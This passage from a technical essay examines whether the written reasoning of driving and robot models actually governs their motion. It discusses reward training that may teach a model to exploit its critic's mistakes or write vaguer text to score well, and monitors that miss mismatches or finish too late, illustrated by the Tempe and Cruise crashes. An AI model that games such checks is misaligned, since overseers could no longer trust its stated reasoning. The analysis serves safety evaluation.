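2. It searches the text for an intended manoeuvre from a fixed list of driving decisions.
3. It uses fixed rules to compare the two.
4. It gives a reward of 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Text without a recognised decision also gets 0.

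The last rule prevents the model from earning the reward with empty phrases. But the program checks only the manoeuvre. If the car slows down, "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the speed bump" earn the same reward, even if the road has no speed bump. A separate reward covers the stated reason. A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference text for the same scene.

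The developers tested combinations of rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Agreement of text and trajectory | Grade of the text | Average distance from the human driver's path | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for the text | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for text and agreement | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
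| With rewards for text, agreement and safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the text improved its grade but reduced its agreement with the car's motion. The grader never received the trajectory, so a sentence could earn full marks even if the car did something different from what the sentence described.

Adding the agreement reward raised the agreement score from 0.62 to 0.85, the 37% improvement that the paper reports. The paper describes no other measure of agreement, so this is apparently the same score that the training was designed to raise. The increase shows that the training worked, but not that a person watching the road would find fewer contradictions.

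The drop in distance from the driver's path is more interesting, because the paper lists no reward in the third row for staying close to that path. The text got a good grade only if it named what the driver did, and it may then have influenced the trajectory towards the same manoeuvre. But the reward could have had this effect even if the text had no influence on the trajectory. A trajectory that braked where the driver braked matched the well-graded sentence and earned a 1, so a network that planned from the images alone would also have learned to brake there.

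The model also seems to produce trajectories differently in reinforcement learning than on the road. In training, it writes a trajectory's 128 numbers one after another, like words, because the algorithm needs a probability for each, while on the road the separate decoder generates the trajectory. The reward therefore acts most directly on a connection between text and motion that the car doesn't use when driving.

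### Better paths without better words

Foutter and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning changed the text Alpamayo 1.5 writes. They ran the versions of the model from before and after this training on the same 200 clips from a public set of unusual driving scenes. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' texts, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's path, both sideways and along the road.

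If better reasoning caused the better driving, the driving should have improved mainly in clips where the text had improved. The sideways error did fall most reliably in those clips, but the trajectory often improved when both texts were equally poor, and even when the annotator preferred the old text. For errors along the road, which concern braking and accelerating, the new version did about equally well with true and false texts, provided the two versions' texts were similar. The old version did better only where one ungrounded explanation had replaced another.

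Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak and inconclusive. "Inconclusive" seems fairer, since they divided 200 clips into six categories, and some categories must be small. A car that follows its text can also take a better path while the text stays the same, because "slow down for the red light" doesn't specify how hard to brake. That doesn't explain the clips where the text got worse and the path got better. Developers evidently can't infer from better driving that the explanations have improved.

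### Pinocchio

The same researchers then tried to train the text directly. Their own driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision chosen from a fixed list, then gives 24 future positions over six seconds. They trained a critic called Pinocchio, a second model that scores the first one's outputs. For each of the five pairs of items in the formula for F, Pinocchio estimates the probability that the two are consistent. Every output of a faithful model should pass all five checks.

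Pinocchio's estimates enter the reward as logarithms:

r = −(average distance from the driver's path, in metres) + Σ log P(pair is consistent) + format reward

The format reward is 1 if the output has the right structure and −10 otherwise. Because of the logarithms, one bad pair can outweigh four good ones. If Pinocchio gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, they contribute −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the total falls to −5.0, which lowers the reward by as much as planning a path 4.5 metres further from the driver's.

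Foutter and colleagues trained other versions from the same starting point with different rewards. One version's reward covered only the trajectory. Another's came from a general vision-language model, which graded the output against a reference using the Alpamayo-R1 grading scale. They trained all versions on American scenes, tested them on about 20,000 German ones, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the pairs. The table gives the percentage Gemini accepted.

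| Pair | Trajectory reward only | Graded against a reference | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Scene description and justification | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and decision | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Decision and trajectory | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and trajectory | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

The paper's main reported gains in faithfulness, 4% and 18%, are the differences in the bottom row, in percentage points. On American scenes, the lead over the version graded against a reference was only 2.4 points. But the path was about 4% further from the driver's than with the trajectory reward alone.

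Pinocchio's advantage over grading against a reference comes entirely from the two pairs that involve the trajectory. Its scene descriptions fitted the image less often than those of the version graded against a reference, so someone who wants to know whether the text is true about the road should prefer that version. Foutter and colleagues suggest that Pinocchio's descriptions did worse because of its critic, which is least accurate on the first two pairs.

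A larger problem is that Gemini also labelled the 40,000 examples used to train Pinocchio, so the reward came from a model trained to imitate the final judge. Four people checked Gemini's labels on 100 examples, and Gemini agreed with their majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. That agreement is good, but the examples predate the reinforcement learning. If the training taught the driving model to exploit Gemini's mistakes, those mistakes would appear mainly in the model's later outputs, which nobody checked by hand.

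Gemini's instructions also let a justification that makes no specific claim about the motion count as consistent with any trajectory, so the model could raise its score by writing vaguer sentences. Foutter and colleagues don't report whether it did. They also trained without a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model, a common safeguard when a reward is imperfect. Vagueness can't explain the whole gain, though, because the model still had to choose a decision from the list, and its trajectories matched that decision more often too.

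### Hazards added to the image

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the training helped in unusual situations. They took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to each image, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the trajectory each responded to the hazard, and whether they were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

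The model trained with Pinocchio passed this last test in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, so the paper reports that it was 1.6 times as responsive. That is about five scenes compared with three, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. Alpamayo 1.5 is also a different model with different training data. The version trained only on trajectories is a fairer comparison, and it also passed in three scenes.

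After training with Pinocchio, the trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes and the text in 12, but only five outputs passed the joint test. So in most of the scenes where the car planned to brake or steer away, its text did not give a matching account of the hazard. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely and still influenced the path. But the simplest explanation is that the image often affected the trajectory directly, even in a model trained to be faithful.

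### What a rewarded match is worth

Training can raise agreement between words and motion in two ways that earn the same reward. It may make the motion depend more on the text, or it may make the model more often write text that fits the motion it would have planned anyway.

Suppose that at some junction a model writes "stop" in 60% of runs and "go" in 40%, and that the car stops in 60% of runs regardless of the text. The text and the motion agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of runs. If training raises both stop rates to 95% but the text and the motion remain independent, they agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of runs, even though the text still has no effect on the car.

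Something similar probably contributed to Foutter and colleagues' results. When they rewarded only the trajectory and not the text, the share of outputs that passed all five checks rose from 27.7% to 43.4%. A better trajectory is more likely to match a sensible sentence, regardless of how the two are connected.

They also tried rewarding the text's influence on the trajectory. One version got a higher reward if its planned trajectory was more probable after its own text than after texts for other manoeuvres. This resembles the intervention that tests causal faithfulness, but only 43.9% of its outputs passed the checks, about the same as with the trajectory reward alone. Another version got a higher reward if its trajectory was more probable with its text than with no text. Only 25.0% of its outputs passed, fewer than before reinforcement learning. A text can make a trajectory more probable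 without describing it. For example, ORION's planned path depended on how often a single word appeared.

The best evidence that training can tie the action to the text comes from Nguyen and colleagues. When they replaced the text, the effect on the action was three to five times as large in Alpamayo 1.5 as in the public version of R1, which had no reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in base model and data. In the same simulator, they didn't find generally higher agreement between text and action in Alpamayo 1.5. Near the feature that mattered, its action agreed with its text more often than R1's did in five of 13 comparisons and less often in seven. If training had mainly taught the model to write text that passes a check for agreement, its agreement would probably have been higher, but this is weak evidence because the images were unfamiliar to the model.

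If the training taught the model to write text that passes the check, a match becomes much weaker evidence of a connection. In the earlier example of an unprompted lane change, a match favoured a connection by 19 to 1, because a connected model would match 95% of the time and an unconnected one only 5%. If training raises the second figure to 90%, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the match is no better as evidence than one on an empty road.

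The training may still have made the text more useful. A passenger who reads that the car will change lanes wants to know whether it will, so more frequent agreement between text and motion helps, whatever its cause. An engineer who wants to correct the car by editing its text gains nothing unless the text affects the motion. The passenger's gain is least certain in unusual scenes. If the model produces the text and the trajectory separately from the image, the two can differ when a hazard is unfamiliar, as they apparently did in many of the edited images.

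Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, avoid rewarding agreement altogether. They have a model that knows the demonstrator's action propose several texts for it. They then choose one text at random for further training, with chances proportional to a weight:

w = p(text, action | scene) / p(text | scene, action)

A text gets a high weight if it helps predict the action and the model might have written it without knowing the action. It gets a low weight if it is plausible only in hindsight. Training on the chosen texts encourages a network to use its words, and it involves no critic that the network could exploit. But a text that predicts the action well can still describe the scene falsely, and the network can still learn the action from the image instead of the text.

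### Tests outside the training

The most direct test would replace the same model's text before and after reinforcement learning and compare the effect on its planned path. As a control, it would put the model's own text back, as Nguyen and colleagues did. If training tied the action to the text, a sentence about stopping should shorten the planned path more after training than before. If training only taught the model to write text that passes the agreement check, agreement should rise while the effect of replacing the text stays the same. Foutter and colleagues had both versions of Alpamayo 1.5, so testing them this way would avoid the differences in base model and data between 1.5 and R1. They compared only what the two versions wrote and planned.

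An easier test uses repeated runs on one scene that leaves the car a real choice. An engineer pairs the text from each run with the trajectory from another. In the junction example after training, the mixed pairs would agree 90.5% of the time, the same rate as the original pairs, because the text and the trajectory were independent. If a car always followed its text and wrote "stop" in 60% of runs, the original pairs would always agree, but the mixed pairs would agree only 52% of the time.

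Developers could also leave one kind of manoeuvre, such as lane changes, out of the agreement reward, and then replace the text in scenes where a lane change is possible. If the network has learned to act on its text in general, it should also respond more strongly to sentences about lane changes, but it probably wouldn't if it has learned particular combinations of words and motion.

People who had no part in designing the reward should judge whether the text and motion agree, and should also count the checkable claims in the text. Annotators working with Yu and colleagues found that 26 of 100 trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 didn't follow their reliable texts, even after training that rewarded agreement. Without a figure for the same model before this training, we can't tell whether that is an improvement. Yu and colleagues also found that the model rarely or never wrote about pulling over,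 crossing a lane line to pass an obstacle or abandoning a manoeuvre. These manoeuvres may be rare in the training data, or the model may have learned to write mainly about manoeuvres that are easy to match. Counting how often the text mentions them before and after reinforcement learning would help to show which explanation is right.

Such tests stay informative only while developers keep them out of the training process. A team that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a test is selecting for passing it, even if the test is never part of the reward.

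## Can a check finish before physical harm is done?

Yu and colleagues tested their monitors on recorded plans, so nothing moved while a judge worked out its answer. On a road, the car keeps going in the meantime. A check can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Timing starts when the first evidence of the error exists. Detection lasts until the monitor has that evidence, decision lasts until it has selected a response, and stopping lasts until the machine can no longer do the harm. A check that is too slow to prevent the harm may still reduce it or help someone explain it afterwards.

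### A car at 15 m/s

For a car it is easier to add up distances, because a braking car covers less ground with every second. If *v* is the speed, *t* the time spent detecting and deciding, and *b* the deceleration, the distance the car needs is

v · t + v² / (2b)

A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking firmly at 6 m/s² stops in 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 m. The distance it covers before braking starts depends on how long the monitor takes. The table uses the times that Yu and colleagues measured for their lane-aware monitor.

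| Judge | Time per check | Distance before braking | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, median | 0.10 s | 1.5 m | 20 m |
| Jev 1.14, exceeded by 5% of checks | 0.16 s | 2.3 m | 21 m |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, median | 3.75 s | 56 m | 75 m |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, exceeded by 5% of checks | 12.3 s | 185 m | 203 m |

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 40 m ahead. With the fast judge, the car stops about 20 m short. At DeepSeek's median time, the car reaches the pedestrian after 2.7 seconds, a second before the check finishes. An engineer can't rely on the median, because half of all checks take longer.

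If the pedestrian is 70 m away, the slow check fails the condition but still reduces the harm. The car brakes over the last 14 m and hits the pedestrian at 7.7 m/s instead of 15 m/s, with about a quarter of its original kinetic energy.

Requiring two flags in a row removed most of the false alarms in the tests with Qwen. If the judge keeps up with the planner, waiting for the second flag would let the robot travel only another 1.5 m.

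### A robot arm beside a person

Factories already work with a version of this condition. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to stop. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed much of the specification. The calculation here follows the 2016 text:

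S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In the example below, a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s. Its ordinary safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to brake. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes when the person's speed isn't measured. The other three values are invented but plausible.

| Term | Meaning | No extra check | Extra check of 0.1 s | Extra check of 3.75 s |
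|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the arm is still | 0.64 m | 0.80 m | 6.64 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 3.85 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.04 m | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |
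| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| S | Required distance | 1.14 m | 1.40 m | 10.89 m |

Each second of checking adds 2.6 m to the distance needed between the robot and people. The largest figure is somewhat too high, since an arm bolted to a table can't travel 3.85 m. But most of the distance comes from the person's walking, which slowing the arm doesn't reduce. Keeping users 7 m from a tabletop robot to give a language model time to read its plan would be impractical.

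A check of the arm's stated reasoning therefore can't replace the sensor that keeps people safe. The sensor can be quick because it measures only distance. It would stop an arm that was following its stated reasoning perfectly if someone came too close, and it wouldn't stop an arm from taking the wrong package if nobody was nearby.

The specification also permits contact between robot and person if the force and pressure stay below limits set for each part of the body. If a check finishes too late to prevent contact, a light, padded arm that moves slowly may bump the person instead of injuring them, as long as it isn't holding a sharp object such as a knife.

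### When stopping does harm

Both calculations assume that a machine is harmless once it has stopped, which isn't always true. If an arm freezes while pouring hot water, the water keeps flowing. If a stop cuts the power to a gripper, the gripper may drop its load, unless a spring or a self-locking drive keeps the fingers closed. A two-legged robot has to finish its step to stop safely, because in mid-step it is already falling towards its next foothold. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 m above the ground, any lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds, so a robot that locks its joints will probably fall within a second or two.

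A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The drivers behind weren't always able to react in time, though the agency doesn't say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.

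How long a check may take therefore depends on whether the effects of the action, and of stopping it, can be undone. If the arm puts cream cheese in the basket instead of soup, someone can take it out, so a check that finishes a minute later is good enough. A smashed jar or a blocked junction wastes money and time, so a late check is less useful, but it may prevent a repeat. An injury can't be undone, so where one is possible, the condition has to hold before the machine acts.

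Even with its best judge, Yu and colleagues' monitor flagged between two and three safe plans for every unsafe one. Making an emergency stop at every flag might be acceptable on an empty street, but hardly with a lorry close behind.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

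| Time before impact | Speed | How the software classified the pedestrian | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | An unknown object, stationary | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, stationary or driving along the next lane | Planned to slow down for a right turn further on |
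| 2.6 to 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | A bicycle, stationary and then riding along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | | The operator took the wheel |
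| 0.7 s after impact | 16.5 m/s | | The operator braked |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a full stop from 20 m/s takes about 42 m, so the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The software recognised the emergency when the car was about 22 m from the point of impact.

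The software then spent one of the last 1.2 seconds before the collision on a check. Uber had programmed this pause, which it called action suppression, so that the software could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. The worry was sensible, but the car covered nearly 19 of the remaining 22 m during the pause. Once the pause ended, the software wasn't allowed to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. Uber later changed that rule.

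The car may not have needed to stop completely. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off during automated driving, would have responded, and found that it would have braked 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 4.5 m/s. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result would probably have been worse. Still, the condition at the start of this section is stricter than necessary when the person in danger is moving out of the way.

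The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from about six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The tablet beside her displayed the route and the car's movement, but the software gave no alert when it began to withhold braking.

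A bystander would have learned little from the car's motion. The car slowed slightly for the right turn as it approached the woman, which could have looked as if it was starting to give way to her.

Uber's software wrote no sentences, but a reasoning VLA driving the car with the same misperceptions might have written, 2.5 seconds before the impact, "Keep going, since the bicycle is in the next lane." The car did keep going, so a monitor comparing the text with the motion would have detected no mismatch, however fast it was. Only a grounding check, which tests whether the bicycle really was travelling along the next lane, could have raised an alarm. A 3.75-second check starting at the first detection would have finished 1.85 seconds before the impact, too late for a full stop within Uber's limits but before Volvo's system would have braked.

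### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise (2024), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and didn't interview the regulators, so the law firm's account of who knew what rests mostly on Cruise's employees and documents.

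| Time from the car's contact with the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the car's lane |
| 0.3 s before | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| 0.25 s before | The software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 8.3 m/s, and the software registers a collision with its side |
| 0.23 s after | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | The car comes to a stop |
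| 1.83 s after | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s after | Traction control responds because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s after | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to its final stop |

Almost no check could have prevented the car's first contact with the woman. The car covered about 6.5 m in the 0.78 seconds after she landed in its lane, and it needed about 6 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². That left less than a tenth of a second to detect her and decide to brake. Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

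The dragging, by contrast, began from a standstill and lasted seven seconds. The left-hand camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. A 3.75-second check that began at the first contact would have ended with five seconds of the sequence left. If the car had waited for the result before moving again, it could have avoided dragging her.

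The Cruise car moved because its designers considered stopping in a traffic lane dangerous in itself. Cruise's cars were designed to stop where they were after a serious collision or a complete loss of the main driving system, but to move out of traffic for milder problems. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that helped to locate collisions could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and selected the response for milder problems. That response would have let the car stay where it was, since it was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

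In Exponent's comparison, an attentive human driver would also have struggled to avoid the woman, but would have noticed the impact and waited to find out what had happened before driving on.

If this car's software had logged its reasons, they might have included an impact to the car's side and a plan to pull over. The car did pull over, so, as in Tempe, its motion matched the software's account of the scene even though that account was wrong.

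The evidence also took much longer to reach people than to produce. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona received data within seconds of a collision. An engineer worked out from such data that the car had moved with the woman underneath it and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the accident. The full video had been ready since 2:14, but the system that processed it notified nobody until 6:28. Senior managers discussed the dragging that morning, but the company's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

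The first public report of the dragging seems to be an article in Forbes on 6 October. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video for regulators on 3 October, but poor internet connections probably spoiled several showings, and the staff didn't point out the dragging. The firm found no proof that they meant to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Koopman (2024), who analysed the accident using Quinn Emanuel's report, adds that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%. Anyone on that corner could have seen how the car moved, but the recording that settled what had happened belonged to Cruise.

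### The cost of waiting

If a stationary robot can wait safely, its operator could have every movement checked before it starts, but the robot would then spend much of its time standing still. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, measured this kind of idle time in a two-armed robot that placed vegetables on plates and blocks on a shelf, though the delay came from planning rather than a safety check. A large model wrote a list of target positions, one number at a time, and a smaller model turned each target into movement. A request took 1.27 seconds on average and produced about half a second of motion, so the arms were idle 71% of the time.

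The researchers built this slow version as a baseline. When they made the planner write each target in one step, a request took 0.29 seconds and the arms moved 66% of the time. The slow version succeeded in 48 of 60 attempts and the fast one in 46, so the longer wait didn't noticeably improve the success rate.

Their timings allow a rough estimate of how much a safety check would slow a robot. Suppose the faster robot also had to wait for a monitor before each half-second of motion. With a 0.1-second check, the arms would move about 56% of the time. A 3.75-second check would reduce that to 11%, and a task that needs 20 seconds of motion would take three minutes. Checking longer stretches of the plan at once would reduce the waiting, but the monitor would then be approving movements for an outdated scene. This robot asks for a new plan after every stretch because the scene changes before it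 could finish the old one.

Xie and colleagues also found that the targets the smaller model waited for had little effect on the movements it produced. In simulation, they replaced each target position with the arm's current position and kept the images, the instruction and the random noise fixed. This changed the movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise alone did, and the success rate stayed at 91.0%. A monitor that approved those targets would have delayed the robot to check something that barely affected its motion. After the researchers redesigned the connection between the two models and retrained them, the same replacement lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. It makes sense to run this test before making a robot wait for such a check.

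### When the motion leaves enough time

Physical action is slow compared with computation, which is a fair argument for watching robots. A program can delete a file in a millisecond, while a robot arm needs a second or more to cross a table, and its path shows where it is going before it arrives. In Tempe, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

In the example of the hand and the two cups, we can calculate how slowly the hand must move for a check to finish in time. Halfway to the right-hand cup, with half a metre to go, an observer who strongly expects short paths is 88% confident of the goal. If the monitor starts checking then, takes 3.75 seconds, and the arm needs up to 0.1 seconds to stop, the hand can move at no more than 0.13 m/s, so the whole reach takes nearly eight seconds. A 0.1-second check would allow a speed of 2.5 m/s. A human supervisor may need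 an even slower arm, because the people who watched Wang and colleagues' competent robot stepped in when only about 15% of the path was left, at least when the arm's motion didn't obscure its goal.

The useful warning time is shorter than the whole movement because it starts only when the motion departs from what a harmless robot would do. An arm that carries a glass to the sink and an arm that is about to drop it beside the sink may follow the same path until the fingers open. A gripper that crushes a piece of fruit approaches it the same way as one that picks it up gently. In these cases, a slow approach gives a monitor no additional evidence, and the last part of the action may take a tenth of a second.

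In traffic, dangerous motion can look normal. The self-driving car that killed a woman in Tempe held its lane at a nearly steady speed, as it would have on an empty road, so an observer could tell something was wrong only by looking at the woman. Early motion gives a useful warning when the error shows in the robot's path, the robot moves slowly enough for the monitor to react, and it has somewhere safe to stop.

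## Can an action be checked before the robot carries it out?

A plan does no harm until the robot carries it out, so the usual way to avoid checks that finish too late is to check the planned trajectory, or the text that precedes it, and let the robot move only if the check passes. A bad plan then wastes some computing time, and the model can produce another. The robot has to wait for the result, which is possible for an arm at a table but not for a moving car.

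Motion is attractive as evidence mainly because anybody can see it. Checking plans loses this advantage, since the plans exist only in the operator's computers. Filtering plans also makes the visible motion less informative. If a monitor rejects nine dangerous plans and the car drives the tenth, a bystander sees the same safe manoeuvre as if the model had planned it at the first attempt. Only someone with access to the operator's log can tell how often the model produces dangerous plans.

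Checking a plan also requires predicting its outcome. A car on a dry road mostly follows the path its controller receives, so the hard part is predicting what other road users will do. For a robot arm, the outcome depends on contact, and a list of hand positions doesn't show whether a can will slip out of the fingers or knock over the jar beside it.

### Ten attempts in a simulator

Wu and colleagues, who reported the soup case, built a method called SEAL to catch such errors before the arm moves. It works on one step of the task at a time:

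1. The model writes its plan, including the step to do now.
2. It generates ten different sequences of movements for that step. Each runs in its own copy of the simulator, because the model needs to see the result of one movement before it chooses the next.
3. A sequence ends when the model outputs the marker for writing text again.
4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives an image from the start of the task, images of the sequence's final state and the text of the step. It answers whether the step has succeeded.
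5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

The researchers tested SEAL on simulated household tasks, with 50 attempts at each. They compared it with the same reasoning VLA without the check, with π0 (a VLA that writes no text) and with V-GPS. V-GPS has π0 propose several short movements and picks the one that a learned critic scores highest. The table gives success rates in percent for models trained on the largest of their three datasets.

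| Test | π0 | V-GPS | Reasoning VLA, no check | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 85 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 71 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects added or swapped | 84 | 83 | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 23 | 25 | 45 |
| Thirteen new combinations of known skills | 16 | 16 | 38 | 53 |

The gain in the first row is probably closer to six points than eight, because the paper's results for the ten separate tasks average 91% without the check. On one of the new combinations, putting the soup and the butter in the basket, SEAL raised success from 42% to 60%, so the arm still failed in two attempts out of five.

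SEAL can only choose among the sequences the model produces. With the smallest training set, it scored 16% on new combinations, compared with 18% without the check. With the largest training set, it completed the task with the milk and the butter in only 4% of attempts, because the unchecked model never completed it.

GPT-4o's mistakes matter most in exactly these cases. Let *p* be the chance that a single sequence carries out the step, *s* the chance that the judge approves a good sequence and *f* the chance that it approves a bad one. Then

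P(approved sequence is good) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the judge approves 90% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones. (These two values are invented.)

| Chance that one sequence is good | Chance that at least one in ten is good | Chance that an approved sequence is good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 20% | 89% | 69% |
| 2% | 18% | 16% |

In the last row, the judge would still approve at least one of the ten sequences 71% of the time. When a weak model has many attempts, the judge therefore usually lets the robot move, and the movement it approves is usually wrong.

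Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, probably because images from a robot's wrist camera are unlike those it was trained on. It also did worse when objects hid one another. GPT-4o is given only images from the beginning and end of a sequence, so it would approve one in which the robot knocked a glass across the table while reaching for the soup, if the final images didn't show that this had happened.

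The comparison doesn't show how much the written plan contributes. V-GPS had neither the simulator nor GPT-4o, so SEAL's lead could come from either. A fairer control would simulate ten attempts and have GPT-4o judge them against the original instruction, without the model's own text.

SEAL enforces consistency between the text and the arm's motion, although Wu and colleagues say it enforces faithfulness. The arm does what the text describes because GPT-4o has rejected the action sequences that didn't match, so a match is no longer evidence that the text influenced the model.

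### Predicting outcomes on a real table

In these experiments, the simulator predicted every outcome perfectly because it was a copy of the test environment. After each approval, the program set all ten copies to the final state of the approved sequence and continued from there. In effect, the arm could try each step ten times and undo the failures. On a real table, the robot would need a model of the objects' shapes, weights and friction, and errors in that model would lead to wrong approvals. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using a learned world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change) or a digital twin (a simulation built to match a particular place).

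In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) check plans for moving four coloured blocks before a cheap robot arm carries them out. GPT-4o proposes three plans, each a list of commands such as placing the red block to the left of the blue one. A world model trained only in a digital twin predicts the scene after each command. A critic then estimates whether the final scene meets the goal.

On 42 real scenes, the system ranked a correct plan first in 71.4% of cases when it worked from the camera image, compared with about 6% for picking a plan at random. The rate rose to 97.6% when a program first located the blocks by colour and redrew the scene in the style of the training images. Locating and redrawing the objects is easy with four blocks of known size but would be much harder in a crowded kitchen.

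The arm completed 50 of 60 tasks with the check, compared with 32 when it followed GPT-4o's first plan. That first plan was already correct in 56 of the 60 episodes, so correcting the other four explains at most four of the 18 additional successes. The rest came from fewer slips in execution, although both versions used the same grasping and placing software. The check may have led to plans that were easier to carry out, or these extra successes may have been due to chance.

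All ten remaining failures were bad grasps or placements. The check could not have predicted these, or the arm hitting somebody's hand, because the digital twin contained no arm and just moved each block to its new place. Each round of planning took 24 seconds with the check, compared with 3.4 without it. SEAL's waits would be shorter but still noticeable. GPT-4o needs 7 to 10 seconds for each verdict, and SEAL averages only 0.35 seconds per movement because one verdict covers a whole step of the task.

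A developer also has to decide what happens when no plan passes. Eze and Crick's program has GPT-4o revise its proposals up to twice, then carries out the best plan even if none has passed. This never happened with their own world model, but with an older one, 38% of the plans ran without approval. That is harmless with toy blocks. For a robot that could hurt someone, a better default is to leave the decision to the user whenever a hazard isn't covered by a rule that people have verified. SafeGate does this, according to *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of robot software by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026).

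### Correcting the text before there is an action

SEAL assumes that the written plan is right. This was reasonable for Wu and colleagues' model, which always wrote correct plans for familiar tasks when they trained it on the smallest dataset. Driving models are less dependable. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, often describes things that aren't there.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* introduces TRUST, which intervenes while the model is still writing. It uses a value model, a second network that estimates from the images and the words so far how likely the finished text is to be correct:

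V = P(finished text is correct | images, words so far)

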